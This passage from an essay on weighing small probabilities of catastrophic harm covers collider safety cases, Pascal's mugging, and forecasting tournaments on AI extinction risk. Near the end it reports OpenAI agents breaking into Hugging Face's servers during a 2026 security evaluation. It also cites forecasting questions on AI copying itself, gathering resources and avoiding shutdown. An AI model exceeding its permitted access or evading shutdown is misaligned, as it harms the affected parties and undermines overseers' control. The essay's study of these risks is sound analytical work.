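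The safety case for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, shows that expert arguments do contain mistakes. Before the collider started up, physicists put the risk that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about thirty steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. Five years after the collider started, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the safety case had ignored the selection effect from our own survival. Their corrected limit was below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion still held.

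Ord and colleagues still thought the LHC needed more analysis. For illustration, they supposed that people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

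This seems too severe. Even if the whole safety case failed, a disaster would require extra dimensions of the right size, and the collider would have to make a black hole that stayed in the Earth and grew quickly. Someone who gave the extra dimensions a 1 in 100 chance and everything else together a 1 in 10 chance would arrive at 0.1%. But Ord and colleagues are right that somebody should have made this argument explicitly. Somebody also has to redo the work for each more powerful machine. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did this in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV* for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

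### When a precaution pays

The limit of 1,000 expected deaths is a rule about what to do and doesn't affect how likely a black hole is. Similarly, the number of families living with the retardant affects how much the agency should spend on protecting them, but not whether the retardant damages kidneys.

A precaution pays, on average, if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. If it costs C and would prevent a share s of a loss L, it is worth buying when the probability of the loss is above

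C / (s × L)

Suppose an outbreak would cause ten thousand cases of kidney disease costing $200,000 each, a total loss of $2 billion. The agency could spend $10 million on fans for damp houses and prevent half of the cases, saving $1 billion. The threshold probability for buying the fans is $10 million divided by $1 billion, or 1%. The analyst's estimate before the manufacturer's report was 0.85%, so the fans were not quite worth buying. If the outbreak would cause ten times as much damage, the threshold would fall to 0.1% and the agency should buy them.

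Tests are worth buying at a lower probability than fans because they are cheap and the agency can wait for the results before buying fans. Suppose $300,000 would pay for tests in a few hundred homes, and the results would settle the matter before anyone became ill. If the warning is true, the agency avoids $1 billion in losses by spending $10 million on fans, for a net benefit of $990 million. The tests are therefore worth buying if the probability is above about 0.03%. They are well worth buying at 0.85%, but not at 1 in 12,000, the estimate after the manufacturer's report.

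Real tests would probably be less conclusive, which would raise the threshold. An agency that especially dislikes large losses would accept a lower threshold. Either way, the analyst shouldn't report 2% instead of 0.85% to make sure her director pays for the tests. If the director also allows for the size of the harm, the two of them will count it twice.

### Big Bang, Low Bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) says that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wants a slogan for this principle that people will remember as easily as "correlation is not causation". Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that called talk of an AI doomsday "fearmongering" and urged people to stop it and concentrate on present harms. He thought the editors had overlooked how low the bar for taking such talk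 seriously should be.

His main historical example is the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Six months before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster joints, had warned their managers that a failure could kill the crew. The day before the launch, with temperatures forecast to fall below freezing, Roger Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to fly. Thiokol's managers agreed at first and recommended a delay. On a conference call, one NASA official said he was "appalled", and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers, and all seven astronauts died the next day.

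Engineers couldn't prove that the cold would make Challenger's seals fail, but delaying the launch didn't require proof. Suppose a few days' delay would have cost $5 million, and losing the shuttle and its crew would have cost $5 billion. A delay that removed the danger was then worthwhile if the cold added more than a 0.1% risk. NASA's engineers already put the ordinary risk at about 1 in 100 per flight. The officials treated the lack of proof as permission to launch, when they should have asked for good evidence that the seals would hold.

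Price relates this to the philosopher Heather Douglas's point that institutions set the burden of proof according to how bad each kind of error would be. An emergency room admits many people with harmless chest pain to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court acquits some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. He concludes that dismissing a warning of human extinction requires an exceptionally strong case.

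*Challenger* illustrates the principle well, but Price chose it because the engineers were right. Managers must also have refused other requests for delays with no accident following, and few people remember those cases. The example therefore can't show how often such warnings are correct. The threshold doesn't depend on that outcome, since a delay could have been the right decision even if the seals had held.

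For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk. He counts about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in 10 million flights. His principle becomes far more demanding if this limit is scaled by the number of deaths. A disaster that killed eight billion people would kill 50 million times as many as a crash that killed 160, so the equivalent limit would be one in 500 trillion. By Ord and colleagues' formula, no safety argument for a new technology could justify such a figure. A low threshold works as a reason to investigate, but as a condition for permission it would forbid nearly everything unless regulators also counted the benefits and the risks of the alternatives.

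One of the two objections Price considers is that the shuttle engineers could use objective probabilities, which nobody has for AI. He replies that this is a difference of degree, because the engineers had no large trials either, and a decision-maker who can't avoid choosing must use experts' rough judgements. His general point is sound, but he overstates how similar the cases are. Earlier solid-fuel rockets provided a base rate for the shuttle's boosters, and AI has no comparable record.

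The other objection is that the principle would prohibit almost anything if someone claimed that the possible disaster was big enough. Price calls this objection reasonable and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. He adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, since people's probability estimates for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts those estimates, but not to critics who think the real probability is tiny, and the size of the disaster can't show that they are wrong. Price advises scepticism toward experts who are too dismissive, but even if a one-in-a-million risk is too high to ignore, that doesn't make an expert's estimate of one in a million less accurate.

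### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call an extreme version of the second objection Pascal's mugging. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is a reason to believe in God. In Yudkowsky's October 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a way to write enormous numbers, and each added arrow makes the number vastly larger. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3<sup>27</sup>, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below.

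The threat is almost certainly a lie, but multiplying even a very small probability by that many deaths gives a huge expected loss. Solomonoff induction's penalty for long descriptions doesn't help, because a few symbols are enough to describe the number. The stranger can increase the threatened death toll much faster than the longer description lowers the probability. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, but he said he couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

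*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a conversation between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to return the next day with many times the money in it. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger is honest. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the money, Pascal sensibly lowers the probability, because he doubts that the man has that much. The mugger then claims magic powers, and Pascal gives a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he will keep any promise, however extravagant. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected return is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

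Pascal loses the argument when he agrees to assign the same probability to promises of every size. Until then, he had doubted larger promises more. An agency could make the same mistake by setting a minimum probability of one in a million for every warning. People could then get its attention just by predicting more deaths.

One reply is that the threat cancels out, because paying the mugger is as likely to cause the deaths as refusing. Ord and colleagues similarly say that dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world, but so might holding on to it. This reasoning works for the pencil, where nobody has any reason to favour either possibility, but less well for the mugger, since people carry out their threats more often than they do the opposite. Even a slight difference in probability would matter if the number of deaths were large enough.

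One response to a very small chance of a very large harm is to ignore any probability below some limit. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests there may be a principled reason to do this, but describes the choice of limit as somewhat arbitrary. For regulators, the larger problem is that risks add up. If each of a thousand factories has a one in two million chance of causing a disaster, an agency that ignores everything below one in a million will ignore a combined risk of about 1 in 2,000. The same post argues against calling every argument about small chances and large harms "Pascal's mugging". Buying fire insurance doesn't fit the name, because the chance of a fire is estimated from records and the insurance company can't increase it by describing a bigger house.

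### Shrinking weak estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, proposed a different answer. He first compares a restaurant that has three reviews, all five stars, with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to each beer at the site's overall average of 3.66. The same formula would give the restaurants 4.0 and 4.7.

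His general version uses bell curves. Suppose the values of a person's possible actions have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that a particular action is worth X. If the claim has a typical error of e, the adjusted value is X / (e² + 1). This adjustment barely changes an accurate claim but shrinks a very rough one almost to zero. The mugger's claim is so rough that its error is about as large as X, so the formula becomes X / (X² + 1). Larger promises from the mugger therefore deserve less attention, since a claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001.

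Independent support reduces the shrinkage. If a hundred unrelated estimates were all near 10, each with an error of 10, their average would have an error of only 1, and the adjusted value would rise from 0.1 to 5. Having several safety arguments for the LHC helps in a similar way. In both cases, the benefit disappears if the estimates or arguments share a mistake.

Toby Ord objected in the comments that neither a bell curve nor its logarithmic version is the right prior for the mugger's case. Under a bell curve, the chance of an effect ten standard deviations above the average is about one in 10<sup>23</sup>, and no one has enough experience to be that confident. Wars and epidemics don't follow such a curve. On Steinhardt's curve, a catastrophe ten times as deadly is ten times as rare. If the smallest harm counts as 1, this prior and the same assumption about error shrink a claimed harm of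 1,000 to about 9 and a claimed harm of a million to about 16. The shrinkage is still enormous, but larger claims no longer count for less than smaller ones.

Karnofsky's result therefore depends on the shape of the prior, and he admits that he usually can't write his own down, because reference classes are debatable. Ord's objection doesn't undermine the more general lesson, which is to move a poorly supported number back toward what one would have believed without it. Karnofsky does this by shrinking huge estimates of importance, and Ord does it by raising tiny estimates of risk. So the analyst should give less weight to a prediction of ten thousand cases if it comes from multiplying several guesses, and she should treat the manufacturer's one in a billion the same way.

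### A prior that falls as the stakes rise

A more direct defence against the mugger is to lower the prior in proportion to the number of people at stake. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a version of this in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, which the encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* dates to 21 October 2007. If one person's decision settles the fate of a million others, only about one person in a million can be in that position. Someone told they have such power should therefore start with a probability of about one in a million that it is true. The prior falls at the same rate as the stakes rise, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

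*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses the drawback of extremely small priors. A stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, a 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros, and the listener sets the probability that the offer is real at about one in a googolplex. The stranger then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. Apparently, the listener should still believe that the offer is fake. If a sane person has a one in a billion chance of hallucinating such a sight, seeing it raises the odds that the offer is real by a factor of at most a billion, which hardly affects a prior that small. In practice, such a prior is very close to the zero prior that Cromwell's rule forbids.

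With a likelihood ratio of a billion and a prior of one divided by the number of lives at stake, the offer is worth about a billion lives in expectation, whatever number the stranger names. The listener should therefore pay the five dollars while remaining practically certain that the stranger is lying. Yudkowsky found this odd result unsatisfying, but he couldn't see a better candidate than a penalty of this kind combined with one for complexity.

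*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more willing to accept such penalties. It defends "dogmatism", meaning extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, as the most promising way to justify refusing him. The post grants that a person with such a prior might still take some long-shot gambles. Yudkowsky worried in 2007 that penalising large scenarios was "a hack". A penalty on everything large would also count against the existence of distant galaxies, for which astronomers have excellent evidence.

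These penalties are mostly compatible with Yudkowsky's rule that extreme consequences don't lower a claim's prior, though they seem to contradict it. Whether a larger number of victims should lower the prior depends on what determines that number. Suppose two identical dams stand in similar valleys, one above a village of 100 people and the other above a city of 100,000. An engineer should give both the same prior of having a dangerous crack, because the people downstream have no effect on the concrete. But the claim that some dam will soon kill 100,000 people deserves a lower prior than the claim that one will kill 100, because few dams stand above large cities.

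Hanson's penalty concerns how likely someone is to hold great power over others. It is useful when a stranger tells an ordinary person that everything depends on them. The analyst doesn't need it, since she already knows that her agency regulates insulation in thousands of homes.

She needs to know how the probability changes when someone predicts a larger harm. Suppose the chemist rewrites his memo to predict a hundred thousand cases instead of ten thousand, without adding any evidence. If outbreaks ten times as large are ten times as rare, the expected number of cases stays the same, and the new figure is no reason to spend more. If they are only three times as rare, the expected number more than triples, and exaggerating would justify more spending. If they are a hundred times as rare, it falls by nine-tenths. Past outbreaks can help her judge which ratio is closest, and the number of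 people living with the retardant limits how many cases there can be, whatever the memo predicts.

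## What forecasters assign and why they differ

An analyst who can't find a good base rate can ask other people how likely a harm is and use their answer as her prior. Published estimates for the largest risks can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The disagreement about AI is unusually well documented because the Forecasting Research Institute has spent several years asking people on both sides to explain it.

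### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Williams, writing with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though another of the institute's posts has the two numbers reversed. Participants made forecasts, explained them in writing, and argued about them in teams. Because forecasts for 2100 couldn't be scored in time to award prizes, the institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other participants' answers.

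According to Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce figures both groups could accept. The two groups' forecasts ended far apart. The table combines the overall medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* with the medians for AI and nuclear war. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

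| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but their extinction estimates differed by about the same ratio for AI (a factor of eight) as for nuclear war (a factor of seven). People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. At least some of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect a general view of how dangerous the world is, which people held before they considered anything specific to AI.

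Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. Some participants blamed the format, which was comment threads with anonymous usernames. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

The experts weren't a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. They also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. A commenter on the announcement suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

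More worryingly, the same comments report that when the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write "1%" on one form and "1 in a million" on another. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, who had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could account for a tenfold difference between two surveys.

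### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had done so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

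| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An analyst can turn this record into a likelihood ratio. Multiplying the experts' advantage on all four questions gives about 65 to 1 in favour of their view of AI progress. But this assumes the four results were independent, and all of them depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to about 2.5 to 1, the ratio of the two averages (24.6% and 9.7%).

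The superforecasters came closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Expecting less change than the experts did made the superforecasters more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

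The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

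The institute found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the scores don't show which group to trust about extinction. The four AI results are a reason to give the experts more weight on how fast AI improves, but none of those results tested the separate claim that a very capable AI would kill people.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy,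 which paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Participants read background material, debated online, and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

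The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median odds went from about 330 times the sceptics' to about 210 times. This narrowing overstates the effect of the debate, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to governments and the public having begun to take AI risk seriously.

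Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, since each side could summarise the other's case. One participant noticed that both sides listed steps and multiplied their probabilities, but sceptics listed what must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group listed what must go right for it to survive. With five independent steps at 60% each, the sceptics' method gives an 8% chance of extinction and the concerned group's gives an 8% chance of survival.

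Participants also proposed events that could change their minds by 2030. The event expected to narrow the gap most was a conclusion by METR or a similar group that AI could plan how to copy itself, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The median concerned participant gave this event a 25% chance and the median sceptic gave it 1%. For a typical pair with a gap of 22.7 percentage points, learning whether it happened would close the gap by only about 1.2 points on average, mostly because the concerned participant would worry slightly less if it didn't.

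The sceptics' low estimates limited how much they could expect any event by 2030 to raise them. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also think she has more than a 10% chance of learning something that will raise her estimate to 1%, because the average of her possible future estimates has to equal her present one. Several popular questions turned out to be irrelevant to the median person on either side, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before their release.

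### Different priors or different readings

Two people who have different priors but agree on what a piece of evidence means should multiply their odds by the same factor when they see it. The participants' forecasts allow a rough test of whether the groups agree in this way. The table gives each group's median probability of catastrophe if an event happens by 2030 and if it doesn't, with the ratio between the two odds in brackets.

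| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% or 22.8% (1.1) | 1% or 0.1% (10) |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 28% or 16.7% (1.9) | 1% or 0.02% (50) |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 6% or 32.4% (0.13) | 0.1% or 0.1% (1) |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for a year | 40% or 18.9% (2.9) | 0.2% or 0.12% (1.7) |

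The ratios differ a great deal, so the groups would interpret the same news differently. Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. The sceptics would see the testers' finding as a real-world demonstration of something they had only seen argued in theory. Some concerned participants already expected such a finding, and a few would be reassured that testers had caught the problem in time.

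These numbers are rough. Most of the forecasts took ten minutes or less, the medians in one cell may come from different people, and the researchers calculated the figures for an event not happening instead of asking for them. When participants spent an hour reconsidering one question, the median concerned participant switched from treating the event as bad news to treating it as good news.

Much of the gap also depends on the definition of the harm and the deadline.

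| Harm caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (first forecast) | 25% | 0.1% | 330 |
| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 |
| Extinction, loss of half the population or very low well-being, by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 6.5 |
| The same three outcomes within a thousand years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |

Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that companies might build powerful systems without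 using them widely.

These expectations depend partly on priors. Many sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group more often started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. In Freitas-Groff's exercise, the average for newly capable species was over a thousand times the average for known extinction threats, so the choice of reference class could by itself produce a gap as large as the one between the two groups. Both groups accepted Sagan's maxim about extraordinary claims, but they disagreed about whether it was more extraordinary for AI to kill everyone or for humans to live safely beside machines smarter than themselves.

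Nobody recorded what participants believed before they had heard any arguments about AI, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gap comes from different priors and how much from different assessments of the arguments. If the concerned group gave the theoretical arguments a likelihood ratio of 20 and the sceptics gave them 2, that would explain a factor of 10 in the original gap of 330, leaving a factor of 33 for priors. If the concerned group's ratio were 66, the arguments would explain a factor of 33 and priors a factor of 10. Rosenberg and colleagues say the groups began with different priors and got little new evidence from reading and discussion. That fits how little their forecasts changed, but the first table suggests that new evidence wouldn't necessarily have brought them together.

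### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the institute, gives the panel's estimate of an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Both figures imply roughly the same yearly risk, which would add up to about 6% by 2100 if it stayed constant. That is between the 2.1% that superforecasters gave in 2022 for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the 12% that experts gave. The comparison is loose because the surveys asked different people and the yearly risk may not stay constant.

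The institute also launched a dashboard, AIRO, in September 2026. Its figures come from several AI models, which search the web and submit probabilities every week. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that AIRO puts the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

Other published estimates are much higher. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. That is at least five times the panel's figure, for a far worse outcome in less than half the time. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey of researchers whose median estimate for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25%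 or more. Disempowerment doesn't require anyone to die, so the survey and the panel may differ partly because they answered different questions.

Most of the events the 2023 participants chose can still happen before the end of 2030. During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published an investigation in August. The break-in doesn't show that a system has all three abilities in the question about METR, and as of October 2026 METR doesn't appear to have announced that any does.

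The break-in comes closer to a yes on another of the participants' questions, which was whether developers would try to disable an expensive AI system of their own after it sought power, for instance by hacking without instructions. OpenAI did act to contain its agents, but it is a matter of judgement whether an attack that grew out of a hacking test counts, and whether containing the agents amounts to disabling the system. Even a clear yes would have left the median sceptic at only 0.2%, and the median concerned participant at 30%.

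It's hard to tell whether the incident changed anyone's forecasts. AIRO began two months later, so it has no reading from before the incident, and the institute's announcement gives the panel's figures without comparing them to earlier ones. Hubinger's statement came after the break-in, but Harford notes that people inside the industry had voiced such fears long before. AIRO's weekly updates should make it easier to measure the effect of the next incident.

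### Whether such numbers can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on any of these estimates. They object that human extinction by AI has no valid reference class and that no tested model or method produces the numbers. They point out that people would ask for evidence if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. They think a percentage for AI extinction hides the same lack of evidence because people are used to percentages that come from sound methods.

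They also argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that it can't give one if its policy depends on a forecaster's unexplained guess. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and they support forecasting in general. Narayanan even advises the institute's expert panel.

Critics are right that these figures deserve less trust than an insurer's. But their objection also applies to low estimates, since the sceptics' 0.12% has no better foundation than the concerned group's 20%. A government that does nothing because the numbers are unreliable is still acting as if the risk were too small to matter. Writing the estimates down at least lets people see where they disagree, such as on speed, and look for evidence there.

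Unreliable numbers can also be good enough for some decisions. One sceptic in the 2023 project said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. This is true of a measure that is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%. A measure that is worth taking only above 5% would be justified by the concerned group's figures but not by the sceptics'. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a better explanation is most reasonable for measures of this second kind.

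AIRO could partly answer the objection because it also covers smaller harms, such as AI causing a thousand deaths. Harford thinks we might learn something about larger risks from such losses, and they happen often enough to check some forecasts. A good record of forecasting smaller harms would still be weak evidence about extinction forecasts if the two kinds of harm have different causes.

A reader replying to Hanania raised the separate problem that optimistic forecasters may be assuming governments will act. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 10% without regulation and 1% with it, and gives regulation an 80% chance. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. A minister who rejected regulation because the risk was only 2.8% would raise it to 10%. To choose a policy, the minister needs a forecast of the risk under each option.

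### Using other people's forecasts as a prior

The analyst at the building-safety agency could ask toxicologists how likely the flame retardant is to harm residents' kidneys. She should give them all the same definition and deadline, and ask for both a percentage and odds, in case the format affects their answers.

Combining several answers usually helps, as the tournament's medians did, but the method matters when people disagree widely. The final medians in the 2023 project were 20% and 0.12%. Their ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. As with the retardant's two base rates, the average fits if the analyst thinks one of the figures is right, and the geometric mean fits if the analyst treats both as rough measurements of the same risk.

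Combining forecasts also helps more when the forecasters are more independent. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of r, they are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, eleven toxicologists are worth about 1.8, and a hundred are still worth slightly less than 2. She would do better to find one toxicologist with different training than to add fifty who read the same journals. AIRO's models probably share many errors too, because they were trained on much of the same text and can find the same published forecasts on the web.

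The analyst should then check each forecaster's record on similar questions. Skill at forecasting elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting kidney disease, and it takes a long record to judge how well someone assigns small probabilities. Suppose one toxicologist gives each of a hundred unrelated warnings a 2% chance of being true, another gives each 0.2%, and none proves true. That result had a 13% chance if the first toxicologist was right and an 82% chance if the second was, so it favours the second by a factor of only about 6. The analyst should check AI forecasters' records in the same way. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well they do on unusual ones, such as what would happen if some other event occurred.

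Finally, she has to find out what the forecasters already knew. Suppose the toxicologists read the chemist's memo and then gave the mechanism a 20% chance. If she takes 20% as her prior and multiplies the odds by the memo's likelihood ratio of 50, she gets 93%, but she has counted the memo twice. If they hadn't seen the memo, the multiplication would be correct. Similarly, someone can update the tournament's 2022 medians on the Hugging Face break-in but shouldn't do the same with AIRO's figures, because AIRO's models could already read about the break-in when they made their forecasts.

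## Two claims taken from prior to posterior

The chemist's memo is invented, so nobody can check the analyst's estimate. Two real warnings are a better test of her method. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in aerosol cans and refrigerators, would deplete the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 2024 a group of scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. No one published a prior or a likelihood ratio for either warning, so the priors, likelihood ratios and resulting probabilities below are only illustrations.

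### CFCs and ozone in 1974

CFCs had a good reputation. Older refrigerants could burn, corrode metal or poison people, and CFCs did none of these things. Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* puts annual sales of CFC-powered aerosol cans at 2.3 billion by 1968.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, argued that the gases were dangerous because they were inert. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift upward until, at 20 to 40 kilometres, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992).

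Like the chemist's memo, the warning contained several claims. The mechanism was that chlorine from CFCs would measurably reduce the amount of ozone. The size, in Reason's account, was a fall of 7 to 13% over the next hundred years. Molina and Rowland averaged their calculation over the whole globe and did not single out any region.

An analyst who heard this in June 1974 would have had few past cases to count. If she took all industrial chemicals in large-scale use as her reference class, she might start at 1 in 1,000 for the mechanism. Suspected threats to ozone would have been a closer reference class, but it was nearly empty. *Model Predictions*, a chapter of a 1985 World Meteorological Organization assessment, lists the suspects in the order people raised them, and only high-altitude aircraft came before CFCs. The aircraft case was still unresolved in 1974, so it couldn't supply a rate.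 But it suggested that exhaust gases could disturb the ozone layer, and an analyst who gave that a lot of weight might start at 1 in 20.

The table takes both priors through the evidence on the mechanism.

| Date | Evidence | Illustrative likelihood ratio | Starting at 1 in 1,000 | Starting at 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1974 | The air holds roughly all the CFCs ever made | 5 | 0.5% | 21% |
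| By 1974 | Laboratory measurements of the reactions | 20 | 9% | 84% |
| From 1974 | Industry's objections | 1 | 9% | 84% |
| 1976 | The US National Academy of Sciences forecasts a loss | 3 | 23% | 94% |
| 1979–84 | The Academy revises its forecast three times | 0.5 | 13% | 89% |
| 1985 | A 40% loss over Antarctica | 20 | 75% | 99% |

The first ratio reflects a measurement that could have refuted the theory. If soil or seawater had been absorbing CFCs, the air would have contained much less of them than factories had produced. The laboratory results deserve a larger ratio. They showed that ultraviolet light splits CFC molecules. They also showed that, at upper-atmosphere temperatures, the slow step in the chlorine cycle runs six times as fast as the matching step in the nitrogen cycle, which chemists already believed limited natural ozone. These results would be unlikely if CFCs were harmless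 to ozone, but still possible, because some other reaction might have removed the chlorine first.

Manufacturers objected that the theory was unproven and that nobody had observed any loss. They would have called it unproven whether or not it was true. They were right that nobody had observed a loss, but this was irrelevant because the theory predicted hardly any visible loss by then. The atmosphere held only about five years' worth of production at the rates of the time, the gases would last 40 to 150 years, and at constant output their concentration would eventually rise to between 10 and 30 times its 1974 level. The absence of an observed loss was therefore about equally likely whether or not the theory was true, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

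### Four forecasts and a hole

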